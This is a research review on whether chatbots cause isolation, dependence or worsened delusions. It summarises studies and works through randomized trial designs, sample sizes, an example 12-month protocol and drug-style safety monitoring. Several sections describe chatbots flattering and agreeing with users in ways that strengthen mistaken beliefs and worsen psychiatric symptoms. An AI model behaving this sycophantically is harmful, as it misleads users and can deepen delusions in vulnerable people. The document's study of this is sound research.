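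*Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a much longer study in China. Severely lonely students who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months, and improved more than students who relied on standard psychological support. Their social anxiety also fell. If Replika isolated most lonely people within a few months, some sign of it should have appeared in this study. But students in an organised programme may use the chatbot quite differently from people who find it on their own, and Dunn considers it still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

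In the two-week trial, students texted a chatbot, texted a fellow student, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, compared with about 9% among students who texted each other, 404 Media reports. The chatbot also appeared to ease negative mood, according to UBC News.

A person could feel better after every conversation with a chatbot and still become lonelier over a year if the conversations replaced time with friends. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are welcome when there is nothing else to eat but are a poor substitute for meals. This pattern would reconcile the short studies with the 12-month survey, but nobody has yet shown it in a single group of people. Doing so would require a study that recorded mood after each conversation and contact with friends over many months.

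Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The effect of a chatbot on isolation probably depends on whether people use it to prepare for human contact or to avoid it.

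### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

Chatbots often agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Over many turns, this agreement could strengthen a mistaken belief. For example, a user might say they suspect a colleague of plotting against them. If the chatbot responds sympathetically and suggests further signs to look for, the user might take this as confirmation and state the suspicion more firmly in the next message. The model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, so a conversation full of suspicion makes another suspicious reply more likely.

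A little probability shows how quickly confidence could grow. Suppose that the user starts out 20% sure, which is the same as odds of 0.25. Suppose also that they treat each agreeing reply as modest evidence, 1.5 times as likely if the suspicion is true as if it is false. After n such replies,

odds = 0.25 × 1.5ⁿ

The user would be 65% sure after five replies and 94% sure after ten. But if the chatbot would have agreed whatever the truth was, its replies are not evidence, so the correct multiplier is 1 and the user should still be only 20% sure. The error is treating the chatbot's agreement as the independent opinion of someone who had looked into the matter.

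Friends and colleagues normally interrupt the development of distorted beliefs by disagreeing or getting bored. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention increasingly focused on the chatbot as less obvious harms that may come before a crisis. If that is right, isolation and belief distortion could reinforce each other, because a person who sees fewer people hears fewer objections.

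*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* summarises experiments in which users preferred and trusted flattering chatbots. Flattery also made users more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or to repair it. People who are surer they are right and slower to apologise might well lose friends, though the summary includes no measurements of friendships.

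These results concern everyday confidence, which is far from delusion. In the experiment on difficult conversations, the chatbot was often overly supportive, but this did not affect how participants rated the real conversations afterwards, which suggests that flattery doesn't always do damage. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a warm chatbot made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI is conscious, but that change of opinion isn't a delusion either.

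No one knows whether the process continues over hundreds of turns in healthy people. Most people have other sources of information and probably stop well before they reach a fixed false belief. The process may go further in someone who already gives too much weight to coincidences, which is common in early psychosis.

### Causing, worsening or merely appearing in a delusion

A chatbot can have at least three different roles in a case of psychosis, and a news story may fit any of them.

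| Role of the chatbot | What happens | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the delusion | The person would have stayed well without it | More new cases among people randomly given access |
| It worsens the delusion | The person was already ill or becoming ill, and the conversations made the belief firmer or more elaborate | Dated messages that show the belief growing in response to replies |
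| It merely appears in the delusion | The person would have had a similar delusion anyway, perhaps about television or the neighbours | The same course of illness in similar patients who don't use chatbots |

Timing alone can't show whether heavy chatbot use caused a manic episode or was its first symptom. In mania, people often sleep less, talk more and become absorbed in grand projects, so someone entering an episode might send a chatbot hundreds of messages a night in the week before going into hospital. Improvement after someone stops using the chatbot is just as ambiguous, because they usually start medication and sleep more at about the same time.

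In the largest clinical search so far, researchers screened the electronic health records of nearly 54,000 patients for cases in which chatbot use appeared to have done harm, as described in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). Most of the harm they found was worsened delusions, with some possible worsening of mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Unlike news stories, these records were written by clinicians during treatment and not for publication, which is an advantage. But a clinician would usually mention a chatbot only if the patient brought it up or it seemed important. Because the researchers searched for apparent harm, their results can't show how often chatbots made no difference.

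Media reports are more dramatic and less reliable. Chung and colleagues (2026) reviewed cases from news coverage and concluded that systematic research and formal safety monitoring are needed to determine whether they reflect real clinical patterns. Reporters rarely have full medical histories. A good case report can show that something is possible and suggest how it happens, but case reports can't show how much more common it is among chatbot users than among other people, however many are collected.

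Headlines can also present a link as a cause. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper by researchers in London under a headline that says chatbots "appear to be causing" serious psychological harms. The paper, which draws on existing research, says extensive use can be linked to severe outcomes and also mentions short-term reductions in loneliness.

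The broadest overview is *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, by Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026). They found 3,137 articles through five databases and a supplementary search, and included 119. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied but doesn't combine results into an estimate of risk. The articles on psychosis propose ways a chatbot might reinforce delusional beliefs. The articles on problematic use report that it correlates with symptoms of poor mental health, but again, the correlation doesn't show which leads to the other.

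Diel and colleagues included only articles that focused on harm, so the 119 articles can't be counted as findings of harm and weighed against a smaller number of benefits. A similar search for articles about benefits would also have produced a long list. The review is more useful for identifying what nobody has tested.

Of the three roles chatbots might play in psychosis, worsening it has the best evidence so far. Clinicians have recorded apparent cases, and the mechanism is plausible and has some experimental support. It is possible but unproven that chatbots can cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Some cases are surely coincidence, because people have long built delusions around whatever technology was in their homes.

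Worsening an existing symptom can still be serious, for example if a chatbot turns a patient's vague suspicion into a certainty that the patient acts on. *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms*, a PsyPost article, quotes a researcher who finds chatbots remarkably helpful but "not psychologically neutral". The researcher worries that their constant agreement and availability could keep people with psychiatric problems stuck in their illness.

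### How often it happens

Nobody knows how often chatbots cause or worsen delusions, or whether such cases are becoming more common. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* says that no reliable estimate exists and that most of the evidence comes from case reports and the media. Companies have estimated how many of their users are in crisis, but these estimates can't show how many would have been in crisis without the chatbot.

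The search of patient records can't supply a rate of harm either. Dividing the number of harmful cases by 54,000 would give the share of patients whose notes mention such harm. The true share could be higher, because clinicians may not have asked about chatbots, or lower, because some harm they blamed on chatbots may have had other causes. Calculating a rate among users would also require knowing how many of the 54,000 patients used chatbots, and how heavily.

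Grohol cites research suggesting that nearly half (48.7%) of people with self-reported mental health concerns use chatbots, so chatbot use and mental illness will often coincide by chance. Hedrih cites estimates that more than a billion people now use generative AI. Suppose that two people in 10,000 have a first episode of psychosis each year, with or without chatbots. That would be 200,000 people among a billion users. If one in ten of them had talked to a chatbot about their beliefs, journalists and doctors could find 20,000 new cases a year that involved a chatbot, even if chatbots had caused none of them.

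A real harm could also go unnoticed in the same numbers. If chatbots caused another 5,000 cases a year, the total would rise by only 2.5%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary year-to-year variation.

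## Randomized designs that could detect slow harms

The year-long surveys of isolation can't separate the effects of chatbot use from its causes, but random assignment can. Besides assigning people to use a chatbot or not, researchers can randomly choose existing users to stop using it, nudge some people to use it more or less, or vary one of its features.

### A year with a chatbot or another activity

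In the most direct design, researchers recruit people who don't yet use a companion chatbot, randomly assign half of them to use one and the other half to do a different activity, and question everyone at the start and after 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. This design suits harms that build up over months of use, especially isolation.

Repeated measurements show when a harm appears and whether it is still growing, as it would be if a chatbot raised loneliness by 0.01 SD a week.

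| Time of measurement | Difference between groups | People per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.043 SD | 8,350 |
| 3 months | 0.13 SD | 930 |
| 6 months | 0.26 SD | 230 |
| 12 months | 0.52 SD | 58 |

A trial with 230 people per group would probably not detect the harm in the first three months, but it would have an 80% chance of detecting it at six months and would almost certainly detect it at 12. If a gap between the groups opened in the first month and closed by the sixth, people were probably just adjusting to something new.

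The control group needs an activity that takes about as much time and attention as the chatbot. A year is a long time to spend on a waitlist, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* lists its own waitlist as an important limitation. Word games held people's interest in Guingrich and Graziano's trial, but if both the games and the chatbot kept people at home in the evenings, both groups would grow lonelier and the trial would find no difference. A third group that only answers the questionnaires would reveal this, but the trial would need 50% more participants.

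This design relies on most people sticking to their assigned activity and on those who drop out resembling those who stay. Both become less likely with every month. The trial can also fail if participants never become attached. Few people in Guingrich and Graziano's trial kept using Replika afterwards, so a year-long trial should recruit people who already want to try a companion.

Somewhat longer trials are under way. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomized trial in which researchers planned to follow people over several months to learn whether using language models changes what people expect of each other and how willing they are to help. The trial is part of a project that runs until the end of 2026.

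### Taking the chatbot away

In a randomized withdrawal trial, researchers recruit people who have used a chatbot for months or years, then randomly choose who keeps access and who loses it for a few weeks. Drug researchers use a similar design to find out whether patients still need a medicine. A withdrawal trial is the most direct test of emotional dependence. Because participants have already used the chatbot for so long, researchers can use a four-week trial to study a harm that took two years to develop.

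Participants might keep a daily diary of mood, sleep and contact with other people for two weeks before one group's break from the chatbot, throughout the break and for a few weeks after access returns.

| Compared with people who keep access | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Mood drops, then recovers within a week or two | Withdrawal, or the loss of a pleasant routine |
| Mood drops and stays low | Lasting dependence, or the loss of real support |
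| Mood hardly changes and contact with people rises | The chatbot had been taking time from other people |
| Nothing changes | Little dependence, or a switch to another chatbot |

The second pattern is the hardest to interpret, because a lonely person who loses good company will feel worse whether or not they were dependent on it. Questions about cravings and failed attempts to cut down can help distinguish dependence from the ordinary loss of company.

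Social media researchers have used this design on a large scale. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a randomly chosen group deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, according to a later summary in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). They used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

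In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. One group received $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the other received $25 to stay off for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

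When the control group also takes a short break, everyone is in a study about giving something up, so expectations differ less between the groups and fewer people leave in disappointment. Zhao and colleagues copied this feature in their trial of going without AI. But the control group's break makes dependence harder to detect. If the distress of leaving Facebook lasts only a week, both groups go through it and it doesn't show up in the final comparison. A trial of dependence should let the control group keep the chatbot throughout.

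As in Zhao and colleagues' trial, the most dependent people may refuse to take part. Fewer than 1% of the users whom Meta invited to the 2025 trial completed it, mostly because few people click on such invitations. The researchers asked volunteers how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts, and accepted only those who would do it for $25 a week. A chatbot trial could ask the same question, record everyone's price, and offer more money to some of those who want more than the standard payment. The price alone would not measure dependence, since people also ask for more money to give up something useful. Even with higher payments, the trial would miss users who were harmed and quit before it began.

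People who lose access to one app may also switch to another. Leaving Facebook cut use of that app by 37 minutes a day but total phone app use by only nine, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. People who left Instagram moved nearly all of that time to other apps. A trial that blocked only Replika might therefore measure the effect of switching from Replika to ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking many AI services at once, and 81% of those in the two-week group who finished the trial complied fully.

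Even with perfect compliance, quitting is different from never having started. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the example of a teenager who has learned from social media to compare herself with others. Three weeks offline may do little to change that habit, so a trial would show only a small benefit from quitting even if joining had done serious harm. Similarly, someone who lost touch with friends during two years of using a companion chatbot would not regain those friendships in a month without it, so a month-long trial could underestimate the harm.

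There is also a statistical reason for some caution about Zhao and colleagues' result. They designed their trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, but found an effect on loneliness of 0.10 SD. Surveying each person several times made the estimate more precise than they had assumed in planning the trial. Still, when an effect is only just significant and much smaller than the trial was designed to detect, the estimate is often too high. A larger trial should try to replicate the result.

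### Separating habit from loss of control

A person can use a chatbot every day out of habit without wishing to stop. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) designed an experiment to separate habit from loss of control. It covered about 2,000 American adults and six kinds of phone app, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. They defined habit formation as use today that increases the desire for use tomorrow, and a self-control problem as using something more than one would have chosen in advance.

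To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes below in the three weeks after that. Without a habit, use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave another random group an app for setting their own daily limits, with no payment for doing so. Once someone reached a limit, they usually couldn't override it that day. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and 78% of the group set limits that restricted them, which people with no self-control problem would have little reason to do. From both results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate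 exceeds 22 minutes because, in their model, each day's excess use also strengthens the habit.

The same two treatments would work well in a trial of problematic chatbot use. They let users decide how much is too much, so researchers don't have to treat two hours a day as a problem for someone who is content with it. But a person who is deeply dependent and happy about it would set no limit, and researchers would count them as having no problem.

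Wellbeing rose only slightly when people used less, by 0.09 SD in the payment group and by a non-significant 0.04 SD in the group with limits, mainly because people concentrated better. Happiness, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. A chatbot trial could likewise find a loss of control over use with little effect on mood.

### Nudging people towards or away from use

Researchers often can't control who uses a general-purpose chatbot, but they can encourage randomly chosen people to use it more or less. They might offer a free subscription, send reminders, or pay people to cut back. This design suits studies of whether ordinary use of a popular chatbot causes harms such as isolation among its typical users.

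The analysis starts with the difference in outcome between the encouraged group and the others. Only some people respond to the encouragement, so this difference understates the effect of use. To correct for that, researchers divide:

effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share of people who use the chatbot

If encouragement raises the share of users from 20% to 50% and raises average loneliness by 0.03 SD, the estimated effect of use is 0.03 ÷ 0.30 = 0.10 SD.

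*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. The researchers offered a random half of some doctors' patients a chatbot to consult before the appointment, and 17% of the patients offered it used it. The chatbot tended to warn against medicines, and the offer reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. Dividing by 0.17 gives a reduction of 27 points among those who used the chatbot.

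The division is valid only if the encouragement affects the outcome through use alone. If receiving the offer itself made some patients more sceptical of their doctor, and this accounted for one of the 4.6 points, the true effect of use would be 3.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 21 points instead of 27. The less the encouragement changes use, the more the division magnifies an error like this. Reminders to use a companion chatbot could easily cause such an error, because a friendly daily message might itself make someone feel less lonely.

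The result also applies only to people whose behaviour the encouragement changes. People who would talk to a companion for three hours a night with or without the encouragement don't affect the estimate, though they may be at the highest risk.

The sample size is a bigger obstacle. For an effect of d standard deviations, a trial with two equal groups and an 80% chance of detection needs

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

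Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD therefore takes about 1,570 people per group. If encouragement changes use for only 30% of people, the difference between the assigned groups shrinks to 0.03 SD and the trial needs about 17,400 people per group. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the share of people whose use changes, as the table shows for a true effect of 0.10 SD.

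| Share of people whose use changes | Difference between assigned groups | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
| 87% (as in the 2025 Facebook trial) | 0.087 SD | 2,070 |
| 50% | 0.05 SD | 6,270 |
| 30% | 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| 17% (as in the hospital trial) | 0.017 SD | 54,300 |

Strong incentives are therefore worth paying for. The $150 payment kept most people off Facebook, so the researchers needed only a small correction for those who stayed on. Weak encouragement, such as a single email about the benefits of taking breaks, makes sense only for a company or health service that can reach tens of thousands of people cheaply.

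### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can also give everyone a chatbot and randomly vary its warmth, its memory or the length of its sessions. This design suits studies of dependence and belief distortion, which plausibly vary with how the chatbot behaves. Companies can also use the results to decide what to change. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, participants clearly noticed whether their chatbot remembered them, but whether it did made no difference to their emotional or social health after a month.

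*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no assigned chatbot. People with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), although they spent just as much time with others.

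Isolation might begin this way, with people enjoying company less before they seek less of it. Or the dissatisfaction might fade once the conversations became routine. A three-week trial can't distinguish these possibilities, but the same trial with measurements at 6 and 12 months could. It would also need to confirm that people enjoy company less, since the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome.

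One trial can test two features with the same number of participants needed to test one. Researchers could randomly turn the chatbot's memory on or off for each person and, independently, impose a 30-minute daily limit or not. With 3,140 participants, each comparison would have about 1,570 people per group and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD. Detecting whether the limit's effect is 0.10 SD larger when memory is on would require about four times as many participants.

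Ibrahim and colleagues included a group with no assigned chatbot, which helps reveal any harm common to all versions. People may also leave a version they dislike. In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the agreeable one. Over a year, many people assigned a stricter chatbot would probably find a more flattering one elsewhere, and the trial would underestimate the effect of flattery.

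### When friends use chatbots too

These trials usually randomize individuals, while the people around them carry on as before. Felton argues that this design can miss much of the harm of a technology that a whole social circle adopts. A teenager who stays off social media may still have friends who are always on their phones and rarely want to meet. Similarly, a student who gives up a companion chatbot may have nobody to talk to if everyone else in the building spends the evening with one.

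Researchers can randomly assign whole groups, such as schools or student residences, and Felton suggests such trials for generative AI too. These trials need more people than trials that assign individuals, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. With m people per group and a correlation of ρ between members, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For residences of 30 students with a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.58, so 1,570 students per arm becomes about 2,480, or 83 residences. Only a few residents would have to break the rules for the two arms to become alike, which is perhaps the main reason to try this first in schools that already restrict phones.

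Spillovers may be small. In the hospital trial, Chen and colleagues randomly chose which doctors would see any patients with the chatbot, and patients without it received similar treatment from both groups of doctors. Spillovers between friends could well differ, since friends see each other far more often than patients see a doctor.

### An example protocol for a 12-month study

The plan below combines a year-long trial with a randomized withdrawal at the end. It tests a companion chatbot, the type of conversational AI that raises the most concern about dependence.

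| Part of the plan | Details |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who score above average on loneliness, want to try a companion chatbot and haven't used one in the past six months. Past depression or suicidal thoughts are no bar. Current suicidal intent, or any history of psychosis or mania, is |
| Comparison | 1,340 people get a companion chatbot with memory. Another 1,340 get an app with daily puzzles and short stories. The app suggests 15 minutes a day in both groups and sets no upper limit |
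| Main outcome | Loneliness at 12 months, by assigned group |
| Other outcomes | Symptoms, problematic use, a week's diary of contact with people, and use of other chatbots, all at the start and at 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. A random quarter of participants also rate their confidence in personal beliefs every two weeks |
| Final pause | After the 12-month measurement, a random half of each group loses its app for four weeks. Everyone reports mood, sleep and cravings daily |
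| Retention | Payment for every questionnaire, whether or not the person still uses the app. Each participant names two people who can help to reach them. Staff phone anyone who misses a questionnaire and offer a five-minute version |
| Individual safety | A short weekly check on suicidal thoughts and unusual beliefs. A clinician phones within 24 hours of a worrying answer and can suspend access |
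| Stopping rules | An independent board compares the groups at 3 and 6 months. It stops the trial if more people have deteriorated in the chatbot group and p is below 0.01. It doesn't stop early for benefit |
| Independence | Public registration before recruitment. Outside statisticians hold the data, and the chatbot's developer can't block publication |

Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD requires 1,570 people per group. Adjusting for each person's loneliness at the start reduces random variation, so the trial needs fewer people. If the first and last scores correlate at 0.6, the required number is multiplied by 1 − 0.6², which brings it to about 1,000. If a quarter of participants drop out, the trial has to enrol about 1,340 per group.

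If the two groups ended the year equally lonely, the confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.07 SD, which would rule out a large average harm but not a small one. The trial would have only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, the size found in the 2025 Facebook trial. It would also be far too small to detect harms that affect one user in thousands, which researchers have to look for after release.

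The final pause has less statistical power because it splits the groups again. With about 500 remaining chatbot users in each group, it could reliably detect a mood difference of about 0.18 SD.

At the three-month review, with about 1,200 people left in each group, the board would stop the trial if about 11% of the chatbot group had deteriorated, compared with 8% of the control group. A looser rule would raise the risk of a false alarm, because each extra review is another chance for a random difference between the groups to cross the threshold. Many trials also stop early when a treatment clearly works, but this one should continue, because a chatbot that relieves loneliness at three months could still increase it by month 12, and stopping early would miss that harm.

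Excluding people with past psychosis leaves a real gap in the evidence, but it is hard to justify giving them a companion chatbot for a year just to study the effects. A safer trial would recruit people with this history who already use a chatbot, and randomly give half of them a version that questions unusual beliefs more often.

### Cost

Paying each participant in the example $150 for a year of questionnaires would cost about $400,000. Clinicians, staff and software would probably cost considerably more. The 2025 Facebook and Instagram trial offered participants up to about $2.1 million in total just to stay off the platforms. Sums of this size are large for a university but small for a large AI company.

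A company can pay for such a trial without controlling it. Meta's researchers worked with unpaid outside academics in the 2025 trial. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

Analysing existing posts, as Yuan and colleagues did, costs less than a year-long trial but involves no random assignment. A withdrawal trial also costs less, takes about two months and keeps random assignment. It would be sensible to run several withdrawal trials first and reserve year-long trials for the few products that millions of people use for companionship.

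### Control groups that use other chatbots

Researchers can't keep the control group from using ChatGPT for a whole year. Suppose 80% of the chatbot group and 40% of the control group talk to some chatbot about their feelings. Use then differs by only 40 percentage points, so if using a chatbot has a true effect of 0.10 SD, the expected difference between the groups is only 0.04 SD, and the trial needs about 9,800 people per group to detect it. In the example protocol, if the shares were 80% and 20%, the trial could reliably detect an effect of use no smaller than 0.17 SD.

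Researchers can reduce the problem by recruiting people who rarely use chatbots and recording all chatbot use in both groups. But these people are becoming rarer every year, and they may differ from everyone else. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to take AI away from existing users instead. Feature trials also avoid part of the problem, since everyone in them expects to use a chatbot.

The objection is weaker when the question is about one product. If lonely people without a companion chatbot would use ChatGPT instead, then ChatGPT is the realistic alternative, and a family deciding whether to allow Character.AI needs to know how the two compare.

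### Withholding help or prolonging harm

Denying chatbots to a control group for a year seems wrong if they relieve depression, and giving them to the other group for that long seems wrong if they cause dependence. A trial is easiest to defend when informed people disagree about which is true, as they do about companion chatbots.

The control group in the example gives up very little. Its members can still see a therapist, take medication or use another chatbot, and the researchers would help them find treatment if they got worse. Giving a control group puzzles would be much harder to defend in a trial of a proven treatment for severe depression.

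The worry about prolonging harm is more serious. Ethics committees can reasonably ask for designs that reduce exposure when the suspicion of harm is strong. For example, researchers could pay heavy users to cut back or give them optional limits, rather than encourage light users to talk to a chatbot more. Most people who join such a trial already use the chatbot, so the control group carries on as it would have anyway.

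Taking a chatbot away is risky because it deliberately causes the distress it is meant to measure. Someone who relies on one to get through suicidal nights should not lose it without warning. Participants need notice of the pause, a person to call, and the right to have access back at any time without losing payment. People who ask for it back stay in the analysis, and how soon they ask is useful evidence of dependence. These protections will make the average effect look smaller, but they are still worth having.

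### Models that change before the trial ends

A company may replace the model behind its chatbot several times during a year-long trial. Researchers can avoid this by running a model on their own computers, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama. Every participant then has the same chatbot throughout the trial, though it may be out of date by the time the results appear.

Alternatively, researchers can test the product as the company updates it and record which version each person used each day. The trial then measures the effect of using that company's companion for a year, including updates. This result may be more useful to a parent or regulator, because real users get the updates too.

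Updates to the chatbot make changes over time harder to interpret. If everyone joins in January and loneliness rises in July, the cause could be six months of use or a new model released in June. Researchers can separate the two by enrolling people throughout the year. When the new model is released, some participants will have used the chatbot for one month and others for ten. If loneliness rises that month in all of these participants but not in the control group, the new model is the likely cause. If it rises in each person after about six months of use, whatever the date, the length of use is a better explanation.

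Trials of individual features will probably stay relevant longer than trials of whole products. A result about one version of Replika may mean little two years later, but companies will still have to decide how warm a chatbot should be and whether to limit its sessions. A better model could change the size of a feature's effect, so a large change of model would justify a short repeat of the trial.

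## Monitoring harms after a chatbot is released

Some harms are too rare for any affordable trial to detect. If heavy chatbot use raised the yearly rate of first episodes of psychosis from 2 in 10,000 people to 3.6, a trial would need about 170,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Drug trials have the same problem, because companies typically test a new drug on a few thousand people before it goes on sale. Researchers therefore keep looking for harm once millions are taking the drug, and their methods could also work for chatbots.

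### Methods borrowed from drug safety

The simplest method is spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and relatives tell a regulator about harms they suspect a drug caused. It is cheap and can turn up problems that nobody thought to ask about. But many cases go unreported, and reports surge after news coverage, so analysts can't calculate a rate from the total and compare proportions instead. If 8% of reports about one companion chatbot mentioned lost sleep, compared with 2% for other chatbots, the difference would be worth investigating. Slow harms are the least likely to be reported, because people seldom notice them or blame the chatbot.

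In a registry, researchers enrol people when they start using a product and question them at intervals for years. The researchers know how many people are enrolled, so they can calculate rates of harm. They can also ask about loneliness. They still need a comparison group, and confounding is as much of a problem as in the year-long surveys.

Case-control studies start with people who have already come to harm. Researchers might take 500 people hospitalized with a first psychosis and compare their past chatbot use with that of 2,000 similar people who have never had one. This is efficient for rare harms because researchers don't have to wait for cases to appear among thousands of healthy users. However, families searching for an explanation may remember a relative's chatbot use better than people in the comparison group remember their own.

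Usage logs would solve that problem, especially if researchers could link them to health records such as hospital admissions and prescriptions. Linked records can cover whole populations and are good for detecting crises, but they are a poor way to detect isolation, which rarely leads to a hospital visit.

### Comparing a person's heavy and light weeks

A self-controlled design compares each person with themselves at different times. Suppose that 400 people hospitalized with a first episode of mania agree to share their chatbot logs for the 52 weeks up to admission. Each had 10 weeks of heavy use and 42 of light use. If use were unrelated to mania, about 10 in 52 of them, or 77 people, would have had heavy use in the final week. Suppose that 120 did, while the other 280 had light use.

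rate ratio = (120 ÷ 10) ÷ (280 ÷ 42) = 1.8

Admission was 1.8 times as likely in a heavy week as in a light one (confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.2). Genes, poverty and lifelong loneliness can't explain the difference, because they are the same in a person's heavy and light weeks.

The main bias is that mania itself can cause heavy use. If the chatbot had no effect, 77 people would still have used it heavily in the final week by coincidence. If 43 of the other 323 were already becoming manic and had started talking to the chatbot through the night, the total would be 120 and the ratio would again be 1.8.

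Researchers can check whether early mania explains the result by looking further back. If it does, only about 77 people should have been using the chatbot heavily five weeks before admission. A higher number would be harder to attribute to early mania, although some episodes build up over more than five weeks. The check would also miss any harm that develops within days. Researchers can also repeat the analysis with a different activity, such as watching videos online. If that also rises sharply in the week before admission, the illness is probably causing both increases.

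A general rise in chatbot use can also mislead researchers, because people's use in the final week will then tend to be above their average even if they stay well. Researchers therefore need logs from the same weeks for people who were never admitted.

Self-controlled designs, which compare the same person at different times, suit sudden events. They are almost useless for harms that accumulate, because someone isolated by two years of chatbot use is just as lonely in a week of light use. A registry or a long trial is better for studying isolation.

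### What ChatGPT's logs show

Companies already hold the most detailed records of use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations alongside the four-week trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. (The March 2025 version gave the number as over 4 million.) They used 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to check a conversation for one thing, such as whether the user is seeking support, so no person read the conversations.

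The study compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, emotional cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

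The team also received 4,076 responses to a survey. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, and power users reported slightly more distress when its voice or personality changed. Respondents opted in through a pop-up on the website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the people it was meant to reach.

Phang and colleagues also used three months of logs to measure how the share of conversations with emotional cues changed for each power user with at least 14 days of use. The share was flat or falling for most people and rose for a small group. This is evidence against a general rise in emotional use, at least over a few months. But people entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use, perhaps during a bad week, so some decline was likely anyway. The researchers also could not tell whether ChatGPT or something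 else in people's lives caused the increases.

### Small percentages and false positives

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted these into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
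|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people are in more than one row. The numbers also depend heavily on how often the classifier makes mistakes. If p is the true share of users with a problem, s the share of those users whom the classifier catches, and f the share of other users whom it flags by mistake, then

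flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Nearly everyone is in the second group, so even a tiny f matters. The invented error rates below would all produce OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania.

| Real cases caught (s) | Other users wrongly flagged (f) | True share (p) | People, of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 0.14% | 1.1 million |
| 80% | 3 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 400,000 |
| 80% | 6 in 10,000 | 0.0125% | 100,000 |

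In the last row, a classifier that correctly classifies 99.94% of healthy users would still be wrong about six in seven of the people it flags. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't say in its announcement how often the classifier flags healthy users or misses real cases.

A weekly figure is also a poor measure of how long problems last. A weekly count of 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania could mean a yearly total anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each week. Finding the actual total would require following individuals. Signs that persisted in the same people would suggest long illnesses, while signs in different people each week would suggest brief episodes or random errors by the classifier.

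### New evidence in 2026

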